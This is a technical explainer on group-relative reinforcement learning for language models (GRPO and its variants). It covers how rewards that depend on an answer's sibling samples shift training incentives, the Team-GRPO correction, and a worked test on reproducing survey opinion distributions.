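# Rewards that depend on a model's other samples: incentives in group-relative, ranking-based and self-play training

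## How a model's answers come to be scored against each other

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers of large language models use it after a first stage of training on text, largely to improve reasoning and programming. The model writes an answer to a prompt, and a program or a second model scores the answer. For a mathematics problem, the score is often 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise.

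Developers usually sample several answers to the same prompt and compare each answer's score with the others'. They first did this to save computation, and when answers are simply scored right or wrong, it leaves the goal of training largely unchanged. But in a growing number of methods, most of them from 2025 and 2026, the score itself depends on the other answers, which changes the behaviour that training rewards. For example, an answer may score higher because it differs from the others or because a judge prefers it to them.

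### From a reward to an update

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every text it could produce. Researchers call this probability distribution the policy and write π(y) for the probability of an answer y. An answer drawn from the policy is a sample, and the number a scorer gives it, r(y), is its reward. Training is meant to raise the expected reward, the sum of π(y) r(y) over all possible answers.

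Nobody can compute that sum, because the number of possible answers is astronomically large. A small piece of calculus gets round the problem. The gradient ∇ of a quantity is the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that the quantity rises fastest. Because ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y), the gradient of the expected reward is

∇ Σ π(y) r(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ],

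where E means the average over answers drawn from the policy. Samples are therefore enough to estimate it. Draw an answer, work out the direction that would make this answer more likely, and take a step that way whose length is proportional to the reward. This is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. As Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, it looks a lot like ordinary training on example texts, with the catch that the model wrote the examples.

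REINFORCE's gradient estimate is correct on average but noisy. Suppose a scorer gives every answer between 90 and 100. Each update then strongly pushes up the probability of the sampled answer, almost as much for a poor answer as for a good one, and it takes many samples for the difference to show. The usual remedy is to subtract a reference value b, called the baseline, from the reward r(y). The result, r(y) − b, is called the advantage, and its sign determines whether the update makes the answer more or less likely.

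The subtraction does not change the expected update, provided that b does not depend on the sample. The extra term it brings in is b times

E[ ∇log π(y) ] = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of a model's answers always add up to one, so training can't raise or lower them all by the same amount. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for language models and adds that, under suitable conditions, the least noisy baseline to subtract from the rewards is the expected reward on that prompt.

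### The group as its own yardstick

That expected reward is unknown. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict it, typically one about as large as the policy. The Chinese company DeepSeek dropped the second network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. GRPO draws a group of K answers to each prompt (64 in that work) and uses their average reward as the baseline. The other K − 1 answers in the group are a sample's siblings. Three formulas for the advantage of sample k recur in the literature:

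- REINFORCE: rₖ − b, where b does not depend on the group.
- Leave-one-out: rₖ − the average reward of the siblings.
- GRPO: rₖ − the average reward of the whole group, often divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose four answers to one problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The group average is 0.25, so GRPO without division by the standard deviation gives the correct answer an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Leave-one-out, which compares each answer with the average of the other three, gives 1 and −0.33. GRPO's advantages are three quarters of these because its average includes the answer's own reward. For a group of K answers, the factor is (K − 1)/K. As Gong and colleagues note, the expected update shrinks by exactly this factor, which leaves its direction unchanged.

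The standard deviation of 1, 0, 0, 0 is 0.433, and dividing by it turns the correct answer's 0.75 into 1.73 and each wrong answer's −0.25 into −0.58. A correct answer's reward is always 1, but its score falls as more of the other answers are correct. It is 1.0 if two of the four answers are correct, 0.58 if three are, and 0 if all four are.

GRPO and its variants have since spread widely. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) fit ten of them into a single formula in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that advantages measured from the group average always add up to zero, so engineers cannot judge a model's progress from the training loss.

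### Fixed rewards and rewards that move

In the example above, siblings affect the advantage of an answer but never its reward. They enter only through the baseline. Under leave-one-out the baseline comes entirely from the siblings, which the policy draws independently of the sample, so the proof that the baseline drops out applies without change. Under GRPO it applies up to the factor (K − 1)/K. (Division by the standard deviation is another matter, taken up below.)

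A reward can also depend on the siblings directly. For example, a designer who wants variety might subtract from each correct answer's reward the share of its siblings that used the same method. The same correct algebraic solution then gets a reward of 1 if its three siblings all use geometry and 0 if they all use algebra. Such a reward is context-dependent, and the proof no longer holds for it, because an algebraic sample lowers the reward of its correct algebraic siblings. The siblings' average reward therefore depends on the sample and can't be treated as a constant b.

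The proof that justifies subtracting a baseline requires the baseline to be independent of the sample. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, report that the paper behind GAPO, a method that penalises answers common within the group, defends the ordinary baseline by saying that the reward does not contain the model's parameters. That is true, but it does not make the baseline independent of the sample. Gao and colleagues also prove that subtracting the group average does more than add noise, because it makes an answer's effect on the rewards of the other answers in its group count with the wrong sign.

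### What comparison does to a fixed reward

Even when an answer's reward doesn't depend on the other answers, scoring it within a group has side effects. The most obvious is that a group contributes nothing when all its answers earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero, however many of the answers were wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) observes this problem with reward functions that give most of a group the same score. With a success rate of 10%, all eight answers in a group fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. With a success rate of 1%, the figure is 92%. Increasing the group size to 64 lowers these probabilities to about 0.1% and 53%.

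GRPO therefore gives no correction to a policy that always fails, just as it gives none to one that always succeeds. Removing the group comparison would not help the failing policy, because the expected REINFORCE update is also zero when every reward is zero. Davis and Recht stress that no version of the policy gradient can make progress when the model never produces a correct answer.

When a group contains both correct and wrong answers, the strength of the training signal depends on the mix. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the sizes of the normalised advantages sum to 2K√(p(1 − p)) in a group of K answers, where p is the share that are correct. Half of this total falls on the correct answers and half on the wrong ones. For eight answers, the total is 8 when four are correct and 5.3 when one is. Without the division by the standard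 deviation, the formula becomes 2Kp(1 − p), and the totals are 4 and 1.75. Prompts of middling difficulty have the largest totals under both formulas, but their relative advantage over other prompts is smaller with the division.

Davis and Recht find the same effect by analysing the objective. With right-or-wrong rewards, REINFORCE maximises the success probability p, averaged over prompts. For large groups, normalised GRPO maximises something close to the arcsine of √p, which is steep near 0 and near 1. On a single prompt the two objectives have the same optimum, since both rise with p. They differ in how they divide training effort among prompts, and Davis and Recht see no principled reason to prefer the arcsine.

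Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, set aside the groups in which all rewards are equal and study the mixed ones. A mixed group of eight contains at least one correct answer, so its observed success rate is at least 12.5%, even if the true rate is 1%. The baseline is then too high on hard prompts and, by symmetry, too low on easy ones. At a true rate of 10%, the average baseline in mixed groups of eight is 17.6%. Their closed formulas, for advantages without division by the standard deviation, give these averages:

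| Answer (groups of eight) | Advantage measured from the true success rate | Average GRPO advantage in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, on a prompt with 10% success | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Wrong, on a prompt with 10% success | −0.10 | −0.17 |
| Correct, on a prompt with 90% success | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Wrong, on a prompt with 90% success | −0.90 | −0.79 |

GRPO gives too little credit to correct answers on hard prompts and too small a penalty to wrong answers on easy ones. Dividing by the standard deviation does not correct this.

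The title overstates this result, though. Yang and colleagues state that the group average is unbiased when all groups count. Almost all of the drop from 0.90 to 0.79 comes from including an answer's own reward in the average, which shrinks every step to 7/8 of its size. Excluding uniform groups mostly affects the smaller numbers. It nearly doubles the penalty for a wrong answer to a hard prompt from the 0.09 that the 7/8 factor alone would give. Over all groups, the larger weights in mixed groups exactly offset the uniform groups, which contribute nothing. This would no longer hold if a system kept redrawing answers to the same prompt until the group was mixed, because very hard and very easy prompts would then get more than their share of the weight.

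Yang and colleagues also tested a correction that gives correct answers more weight on prompts that are hard relative to the model's recent success rate, and less on easy ones. For wrong answers it does the reverse. With GRPO on the model Qwen3-4B-Base, the correction raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7, and the score on the hardest levels of one of them, MATH500, by 3.4 points. When they replaced the recent success rate with a fixed threshold, the average was still 47.8 to 48.1. This is decent evidence that extra weight on hard problems helps, but weaker evidence that the bias was limiting the model's performance, because the correction would shift effort towards hard problems even if there were no bias.

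Division by the standard deviation probably matters more when rewards are graded. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) work out which policy normalised GRPO settles on when training includes the usual penalty for drifting from a reference policy, normally the model as it was before this training. In a group of two with unequal rewards, the advantages are always +1 and −1, whether the gap is 0.01 or 100, so only the order of the rewards matters and GRPO becomes a pairwise comparison method. In very large groups, the objective becomes the expected reward divided by its standard deviation under the current policy. This deviation shrinks as the policy concentrates on one answer, so the penalty has less weight relative to the reward.

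The policies at which training can settle differ from those of standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate model learns to predict human preferences and supplies the reward. In RLHF, an answer's final probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β), where r is its reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Statisticians call this way of combining two distributions logarithmic pooling. In normalised GRPO, the final probability equals the reference probability times 1/(1 − x/β), where x is the amount by which the answer's expected advantage exceeds the policy's average.

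For example, suppose β is 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, and a prompt has two possible answers. The better one starts at a probability of 10% and earns 0.01 more reward. The RLHF formula raises its probability to 12.5%. Normalised GRPO with groups of two raises it to 96%, even though the difference in reward may be only noise in the scorer. Vojnovic and Yun find that subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation restores a reward term like RLHF's. Their analysis leaves out clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy. The omission should have little effect on where training settles if the steps are small.

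### Why designers bring the siblings into the reward

A right-or-wrong reward gives a model no extra credit for variety. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives the ideal solution for each round of normalised GRPO with a drift penalty. This solution multiplies the reference probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so a rare correct method stays as rare relative to a common one as it was before. Training on finite samples can preserve less variety than this ideal. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. A single sample became much more likely to be correct, but at k = 256 the trained model scored below the original model on two of three benchmarks.

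When they cut the advantages of correct answers to a tenth, pass@k improved on all three, at the price of unstable training later on. Other designers have changed the reward instead, for the sake of variety or because no answer key exists. Gao and colleagues catalogue about a dozen recent methods of this sort, and self-play adds more. The main types are these:

| Aim | How other samples enter an answer's reward |
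|---|---|
| Reproduce the spread of public opinion | The reward falls as more siblings choose the same option |
| Encourage variety | A bonus grows with the answer's distance from its siblings |
| Get at least one good answer | Every member of the group shares the best result |
| Rank answers without absolute scores | The reward is the share of siblings the answer beats |
| Follow a judge's preferences through self-play | The reward is the chance of beating another answer from the same policy |
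| Learn without an answer key | The reward is 1 for agreeing with the majority of the group |
| Generate new training problems | A problem's reward depends on how often the same model solves it |
| Measure an answer against a companion | The reward rises when the companion answer is worse |

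## What training does with an answer's effect on its siblings

When a reward depends on the whole group, each sample receives a reward and also changes its siblings' rewards. A theorem by Gao and colleagues gives the weight of this effect on siblings in each of the usual training methods. The weight is negative in GRPO, so, other things being equal, training makes an answer more likely if its presence lowers its siblings' rewards.

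### Own value and externality

The own value of an answer y is the reward it can expect, averaged over the siblings that the policy might draw with it. Its externality is the total reward that those K − 1 siblings can expect. If y is the first sample in the group, then

own(y) = E[ r₁ | y₁ = y ]

ext(y) = E[ r₂ + … + r_K | y₁ = y ].

With a right-or-wrong reward, the externality is the same for every answer, because one sample has no bearing on whether the others are correct.

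With the earlier reward for variety between algebra and geometry, suppose that every answer is correct. An answer's reward is then the share of its siblings that use the other method. If the policy produces algebraic answers 80% of the time, an algebraic answer has an own value of 0.2 and a geometric one has 0.8. Changing the first sample from geometric to algebraic lowers each algebraic sibling's reward by 1/(K − 1) and raises each geometric sibling's reward by the same amount. On average, the algebraic siblings lose 0.8 in total and the geometric siblings gain 0.2, a net loss of 0.6. The geometric answer is therefore ahead by 0.6 in own value and by another 0.6 in externality.

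### Deriving the sibling weight

The group objective J is the expected average reward of the group. Because the policy draws the samples independently, the probability of a group is the product of the probabilities of its members, and its logarithm is a sum. Applied to the whole group at once, the REINFORCE derivation gives

∇J = (1/K) Σₖ E[ (r₁ + … + r_K) ∇log π(yₖ) ].

So the true gradient credits every sample with the total reward of the group. Averaged over the siblings of yₖ, this total is own(yₖ) + ext(yₖ). The K terms are equal because the reward treats all siblings alike, which leaves

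∇J = E[ (own(y) + ext(y)) ∇log π(y) ].

REINFORCE credits a sample only with its own reward, so the externality never enters and the expected update contains own(y) alone.

The leave-one-out method subtracts the siblings' average reward. Given the sample y, the expected value of that average is ext(y)/(K − 1), and each sample contributes

E[ (own(y) − ext(y)/(K − 1)) ∇log π(y) ].

GRPO's expected update is the leave-one-out update times (K − 1)/K, as with fixed rewards. Up to a constant factor, all these updates have the form E[ (own(y) + α ext(y)) ∇log π(y) ], where α is the weight on the sibling term ext(y). This weight is +1 in the true gradient, 0 in REINFORCE and −1/(K − 1) in leave-one-out and GRPO.

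The usual argument for baselines fails at the leave-one-out step because ext(y) drops out only if it is constant, as it is with fixed rewards.

In the example with K = 4, the true gradient favours geometry by 1.2, while REINFORCE favours it by 0.6 and leave-one-out by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. With K = 2, the preference disappears under GRPO because both answers always earn the same reward (1 if they differ, 0 if they match), so every advantage is zero.

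In *Comparing Each Generation with Independent Siblings Gives Video World Model Post-Training*, Li, Jia and Chen (2026) independently derive part of this result. They train video generators to continue a scene so that each possible outcome appears as often as it does in recorded data. In its simplest form, their reward is 1 if a generated video matches the recorded outcome and 0 otherwise, minus the share of siblings that show the same outcome as the video. They find that subtracting the group average leaves (K − 2)/(K − 1) of the sibling term's weight. In the example with four answers, this fraction is the ratio of 0.4 to 0.6.

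Gao and colleagues' theorem assumes that the policy draws the samples independently, that reordering the siblings doesn't change a reward, and that the model's parameters affect rewards only through the samples. In practice, the samples aren't always independent. Some image and video systems start every sample in a group from the same random noise, so the siblings share whatever features the noise determines. When Li and colleagues tried this with their method, the spread of landing times for falling objects dropped from 86% to 76% of the correct spread. Redrawing a group until it contains both right and wrong answers also makes its members dependent on each other.

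### A team, separate players or a tournament

Each of the three values of α defines a game in which every sample has a player, whose payoff is the sample's reward plus α times the total reward of its siblings. Gao and colleagues show that the expected update is the change that would raise one player's payoff if the others kept to the current policy. At a fixed point, own(y) + α ext(y) is equal for all answers the policy still produces, so no player could gain by switching between them.

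With α = +1, the players form a team whose members all have the same payoff, the group's total reward. With α = 0, each player seeks only its own reward, and training settles at a Nash equilibrium. Under GRPO, a player's payoff is its reward minus the average of its siblings' rewards, so the payoffs add up to zero, as in a tournament. In a group of two, lowering the sibling's reward by one unit raises a player's payoff as much as earning one more unit does. In a group of eight, the siblings' rewards would have to fall by a total of seven units to have the same effect.

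The same game arises in biology when populations are small. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, took the idea of a strategy that no rare mutant can displace and extended it to finite populations. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, explains that such a strategy is an equilibrium of an artificial zero-sum game in which each player's payoff is its real payoff minus the average of the others'. Ireland applies this to firms that sell the same product and choose how much to produce. A firm that produces more than its most profitable amount gives up a little profit, but the lower price costs its rivals more, so its profit rises relative to theirs. If all the firms share one market and copy whichever firm does best, output rises until the price has fallen to the cost of production.

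The value −1/(K − 1) also has a precedent in evolutionary biology. In 1970, William Hamilton proposed measuring genetic relatedness against the average of the whole population, including the individual itself. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) shows that in a well-mixed population of N, this gives a relatedness of −1/(N − 1) between an individual and any other. As in GRPO, this is because differences from an average add up to zero, so if the individual counts as +1, the values for the N − 1 others must add up to −1.

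Hamilton and others concluded that evolution in small populations can favour spite, meaning harm to others at a cost to oneself. Patel and colleagues class such harm as selfish instead. An animal that harms others at random in a small population faces less competition afterwards, and they show that the harm evolves only when this benefit outweighs its cost. Harm between answers in GRPO could also be called selfish, because an answer that lowers its siblings' rewards may give up some of its own reward but gains advantage, which is what training acts on.

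In 1981, the economists Lazear and Rosen analysed tournaments, in which workers are paid by rank. Lazear argued in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989) that smaller pay differences reduce uncooperative behaviour when pay depends on comparisons with colleagues. That remedy would not work in GRPO when it divides by the standard deviation, because shrinking all rewards by the same factor leaves the advantages unchanged.

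The comparison with sabotage at work is limited. A worker can make a colleague's work worse by hiding their tools, but the model writes independent samples without access to one another, so no sample can alter its siblings. It can only change the scores they receive, for instance by using the same method as they do.

### How much of a bonus survives

The sibling weight gives simple formulas for common kinds of reward. Suppose the reward includes a bonus for an answer's average distance from its siblings. Distance is symmetric, so the answer's distances add as much to its siblings' total reward as they add to its own. The bonus's externality therefore equals the bonus itself up to a constant, and the bonus has weight 1 + α in the update.

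Win rates within a group have a constant total, so one answer's gain is an equal loss for its siblings, and the weight is 1 − α. If all members share one reward, such as the best result in the group, the externality is K − 1 times the answer's own value, and the weight is 1 + α(K − 1), which is zero for GRPO.

| Part of the reward that depends on siblings | Weight in the true gradient | Weight in REINFORCE | Weight in GRPO |
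|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric bonus from pairs of answers | 2 | 1 | (K − 2)/(K − 1) |
| Symmetric bonus from sets of m answers | m | 1 | (K − m)/(K − 1) |
| Rewards with a constant total | 0 | 1 | K/(K − 1) |
| One reward shared by the whole group | K | 1 | 0 |

In groups of K answers, GRPO therefore keeps (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of the true weight of a pairwise bonus. That fraction is 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight, and it never reaches 1/2. A bonus that depends on three answers at a time keeps 1/9 of its true weight in groups of four, and always less than 1/3.

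Designers usually add the bonus to a quality score, which keeps its full weight, so the bonus counts for less relative to quality than the designer specified. If the bonus were the whole reward, its loss of weight would only make the training steps smaller, except at K = 2, where the bonus would have no effect.

A bonus that isn't mutual causes more trouble. Some methods multiply an answer's quality q by 1 + λd, where d is its distance from its siblings and λ is the weight of the bonus. When a good and a poor answer lie far apart, the good one gains more. Gao and colleagues split such a bonus into a symmetric part, which both answers receive, and an antisymmetric part, which moves reward from one to the other. The true gradient contains only the symmetric part, since moving reward around leaves the total as it was. GRPO with groups of two contains only the antisymmetric part, and the advantage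 of the first answer is

½ (q₁ − q₂)(1 + λd).

Two answers of equal quality get zero advantage, whether they are identical or completely different. Increasing λ makes this problem worse, because it strengthens the preference for the better answer most in the pairs that differ most. In larger groups, GRPO mixes the symmetric and antisymmetric parts, giving the antisymmetric part more weight. The update is then generally not the gradient of any objective, so training need not steadily raise any single quantity.

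### Restoring the true gradient

Gao and colleagues propose a replacement for the GRPO advantage, which they call Team-GRPO. It compares the group with what the group would have been without the sample. Let R(G) be the total reward of the group G and R(G without yₖ) the total when the scorer treats the remaining K − 1 answers as a complete group. The advantage is

Aₖ = R(G) − K/(K − 1) × R(G without yₖ),

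which is K times the change that the sample makes to the group's average reward. The first term alone gives the true gradient. The second does not depend on yₖ at all, so subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged.

In a group of three algebraic answers and one geometric, scored as before by the share of siblings that use the other method, the algebraic answers earn 1/3 each and the geometric one earns 1, for an average of 0.5. Without the geometric answer the average would be 0, so its Team-GRPO advantage is 4 × (0.5 − 0) = 2. Without one of the algebraic answers the average would be 0.67, so each algebraic answer has an advantage of −0.67. The leave-one-out advantages are 0.67 and −0.22, exactly a third as large. This is the lost factor for K = 4, and with a symmetric bonus it is the same in every group of four.

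The idea predates language models. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer studied how to set payoffs for the members of a large collective of programs so that the collective does well by a common measure when each member maximises its own payoff. One answer, the difference reward, credits each member with its marginal contribution. In their experiments, the payoffs they designed did better than giving every member the common reward, and better than a standard economic remedy for externalities.

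The common reward points in the right direction but is noisy, because each member's credit also reflects what the others did. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* measured how much this noise slows learning in a simulation of agents choosing when to visit a bar. Both kinds of reward led to the best outcome, but the common reward took 5 times as long in one version of the problem and more than 30 times as long in another.

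*Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly notes that when language-model training credits every sample with a joint result of k samples, the variance of the gradient estimate grows with k. To reduce this variance, the paper subtracts a leave-one-out term and proves that the estimate stays correct on average. *Poly-EPO* (2026), which trains models to explore several strategies, rejects such terms so that all members of a set share the credit equally. Equal sharing is a design choice that the true gradient does not require. *Poly-EPO* instead averages over many small sets taken from a larger draw, so it needs more samples than one set contains.

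When the bonus is computed from pairs of answers, Team-GRPO needs no extra model calls, because the scorer already has a table of distances between all answers and can leave one out by deleting its row and column. If a judge model scores the group as a whole, a group of K answers takes K + 1 calls instead of one, or nine calls for a group of eight. Groups of two need a special baseline, because leaving one answer out leaves the other with nothing to be compared to. Gao and colleagues estimate the missing value from the remaining answer's quality and the rest of the batch.

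Team-GRPO is also noisier than leave-one-out. Gao and colleagues calculated the variance of both for a diversity bonus at a randomly chosen policy, after adjusting for step size. Team-GRPO's variance was 1.1 to 2.1 times as high for groups of 4, 8 and 16, and 5.3 times as high for groups of 3. In the same calculation, GRPO's expected update differed from the true gradient by 39% to 86%. Using more prompts per step reduces the noise but not this error.

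### Exact checks on small problems

Gao and colleagues calculated the expected update exactly by going through every group that a policy could produce, using up to six possible answers, groups of 2 to 10, and randomly generated rewards. The theorem held to within rounding error. This confirms the algebra, but it can't show how a large model behaves in training. To test that, they trained a model with 9 billion parameters on four-option prompts, and its answer shares ended close to the predicted fixed points.

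They also calculated where each method settles under six reward structures from recent work. The table gives the group objective at that point as a percentage of the value Team-GRPO reaches. Under "split credit", the members who earn a unit of reward divide it among themselves.

| Reward | GRPO, K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | REINFORCE, K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a target distribution | −31 | 67 | 75 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
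| Quality × distance | 83 | 90 | 96 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Correctness × number of strategies | 67 | 53 | 44 | 100 | 98 | 83 |
| Valid answers that occur only once | 3 | 94 | 40 | 100 | 94 | 40 |
| Split credit for each distinct answer | 61 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Split credit for at least one correct answer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the table, GRPO never does better than REINFORCE, and with groups of two it usually does much worse. But the group average isn't always the cause of the loss. For valid answers that occur only once, REINFORCE loses just as much as GRPO with groups of eight, because it also leaves out externalities. Neither method loses anything in the last row. The sizes of the gaps depend on the small examples used, so they are a poor guide to how much a particular system would lose.

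Two common features of GRPO might change these results, and the first is clipping. Clipping doesn't move the fixed points, because the expected update there is zero and there is nothing to clip. In simulations with up to eight passes over each batch, the policies ended within 0.074 of the fixed points, measured as the sum of the differences in answer probabilities, while the fixed points of GRPO and Team-GRPO were 0.50 to 1.10 apart.

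Dividing by the standard deviation can do more damage than subtracting the average. Li and colleagues prove that when there are only two possible outcomes, the division removes their sibling term completely. Within a group, all videos with the same outcome have the same reward, so there are only two reward values. The sibling term changes the gap between them but never which one is higher, and the division erases the size of the gap. Training then drives the model towards the more common outcome, as it would without the sibling term.

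With more than two outcomes, dividing by the standard deviation removes only part of the benefit. Li and colleagues measured the largest difference between the cumulative curves of the generated landing times and the correct distribution. It was 0.241 with their method, 0.293 to 0.322 when they divided by the standard deviation, and 0.329 with an ordinary reward for matching the record. In Gao and colleagues' examples, the division did not consistently help or hurt. In one, it brought the policy closer to the best mix of answers, but across the six reward structures it moved GRPO's results by at most 9 points and closed none of the gaps.

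### Larger groups and larger bonuses

*SocialRL* (2026) shows that, with fixed rewards, sampling more answers per prompt shrinks the remaining bias in normalised GRPO in proportion to 1/K. With context-dependent rewards, α also approaches 0 as K grows, but the true gradient has α = +1, so larger groups can at best turn GRPO into REINFORCE. In Gao and colleagues' experiment with survey questions, groups of eight ended hardly closer to public opinion than groups of four.

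Sometimes larger groups don't achieve even that. The update contains α times the externality, and if each sample affects all its siblings, the externality can grow as fast as α shrinks. A reward shared by the whole group has zero weight in GRPO at every K. In the table, GRPO's result for correctness times strategies falls from 67% to 44% as groups grow, because GRPO settles on a single strategy while larger groups have room for more.

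Increasing the bonus's weight is a better remedy. For a symmetric pairwise bonus, multiplying the weight by 2(K − 1)/(K − 2) restores the true balance exactly, which means a factor of 3 for groups of four and 7/3 for groups of eight. A developer who tunes the weight by experiment might find roughly this value without knowing the theorem. No factor works for groups of two, because the bonus drops out of the update.

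When the reward is quality times distance, no factor is exactly right for any group size. Gao and colleagues tested graded quality scores and continuous distances. With the best weight they could find, GRPO reached 11% of Team-GRPO's objective for groups of two, 89% for groups of four and 96% for groups of eight. Careful tuning therefore recovers most of the loss for groups of eight or more, at least in these small examples. The case against GRPO is strongest for very small groups and for rewards that the whole group shares.

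### Is the group objective the right target?

One can also object that nobody asked to maximize the group's average reward. Gao and colleagues reply that a designer may want α = +1 or α = 0, but would never want to reward an answer for lowering its siblings' rewards. They add that the methods they study are judged on whole sets of answers, by measures such as coverage or pass@k, which suggests α = +1.

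This argument is convincing for diversity bonuses but not for every context-dependent reward. Within-group win rates always have the same average, so their group objective is constant and its gradient is zero. A designer who uses win rates must want something else, probably for each answer to do well against its current siblings. For this purpose α = 0 is right, and GRPO differs only in making the step K/(K − 1) times as long. Some other group objectives reward deliberately weak answers.

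Li and colleagues also intend α = 0. If an outcome occurs in 65% of the data, training on their simplest reward settles at 65% when the sibling term counts once. Following the true gradient of the average reward would count that term twice, and training would settle at 57.5%, too close to an even split. They therefore keep the reward and change only the baseline, by recomputing the siblings' rewards as if the sample were absent. Gao and colleagues give a similar formula for any chosen α.

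GRPO's error is much smaller when measured against α = 0. GRPO keeps 2/3 of a symmetric pairwise term in groups of four and 6/7 in groups of eight. With these group sizes, the simplest reward of Li and colleagues would settle at 72.5% and 67.5%, respectively, instead of 65%. Their full reward is even less sensitive because it gives rare outcomes more weight. With groups of eight, using the ordinary group average raised the gap in landing times only from 0.241 to 0.243. With groups of two, GRPO removes a symmetric pairwise term entirely, whichever of the two targets the designer intends.

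## Case: reproducing the spread of public opinion

A language model asked the same survey question many times tends to repeat itself, even when people disagree about the answer. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked a chat model whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, but 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it in surveys. Asking the model to answer as someone from a given country changed its answers but could replace one uniform view with another. When it answered as a Russian, it called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74% of the time, compared with about 31% of Russians.

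Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Such a model would be useful for simulating populations and for testing survey questions before asking people. They knew of no training procedure that aimed directly at matching a population's answers in this way. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) still finds many papers that measure the mismatch between models and populations, but few that try to remove it.

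A reward that scores each answer separately can't train a model to reproduce the spread of public opinion. No single answer to an opinion question is correct, and rewarding popular answers would teach the model to give the most popular one every time. The reward has to depend on how often the model gives each answer, which can only be measured across several samples.

### A reward with a penalty for agreement

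Let t(y) be the share of the population that chooses answer y. The reward that Gao and colleagues study is

rₖ = 2t(yₖ) − (the share of siblings that gave the same answer as sample k).

A popular answer earns more, but each sibling that gives the same answer lowers the reward. The policy gives answer y with probability π(y), and each sibling then matches it with the same probability. The expected reward is therefore

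2 Σ t(y) π(y) − Σ π(y)² = Σ t(y)² − Σ (π(y) − t(y))².

The first sum on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is the squared distance between the policy and the population, so the group objective is highest when the policy matches the population exactly.

Whether training gets there depends on the sibling weight α. An answer's own value is 2t(y) − π(y). Its externality is −π(y) plus a constant, because the penalty is mutual. Training therefore acts on

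2t(y) − (1 + α) π(y),

which must be equal for all surviving answers at a fixed point. To find that point, multiply the target shares by 2/(1 + α), subtract the same amount from each, and set negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the shares add up to 1.

Suppose that 45%, 30%, 15% and 10% of a population choose options A, B, C and D. For GRPO with four samples, α is −1/3 and the multiplier is 3, which gives 1.35, 0.90, 0.45 and 0.30. Subtracting 0.625 leaves 0.725 and 0.275 for the first two options and nothing for the others. The other methods settle as follows:

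| Method | A | B | C | D | Squared distance to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, K = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.425 |
| GRPO, K = 4 | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0 | 0 | 0.109 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 0.675 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 | 0.084 |
| REINFORCE | 0.633 | 0.333 | 0.033 | 0 | 0.058 |
| True gradient | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |

With a group of two samples, the penalty cancels under GRPO, so the policy ends up giving only the most popular answer. With an extremely large group, GRPO would converge to the same policy as REINFORCE, but that policy would still stop giving option D, which a tenth of the population chooses.

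### The test on survey questions

Gao and colleagues tested these predictions on GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset that Durmus and colleagues compiled from 2,556 multiple-choice questions in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They told Qwen3.5-9B to imagine being a randomly selected adult in a given country and to reply with one option letter. The target was that country's distribution of survey answers, excluding "don't know" and refusals. They trained the model for 200 steps with 256 answers each, then tested it on 510 questions not used in training.

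The untrained model had an average squared error of 0.197 on the test questions. After training, the errors were:

| Method | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| REINFORCE | 0.131 | same expected update | same expected update |
| Poly-EPO, using pairs | needs more samples | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

On a question with two options, an error of 0.197 means each share is off by 31 percentage points, an error of 0.491 means 50 points, and an error of 0.081 means 20 points.

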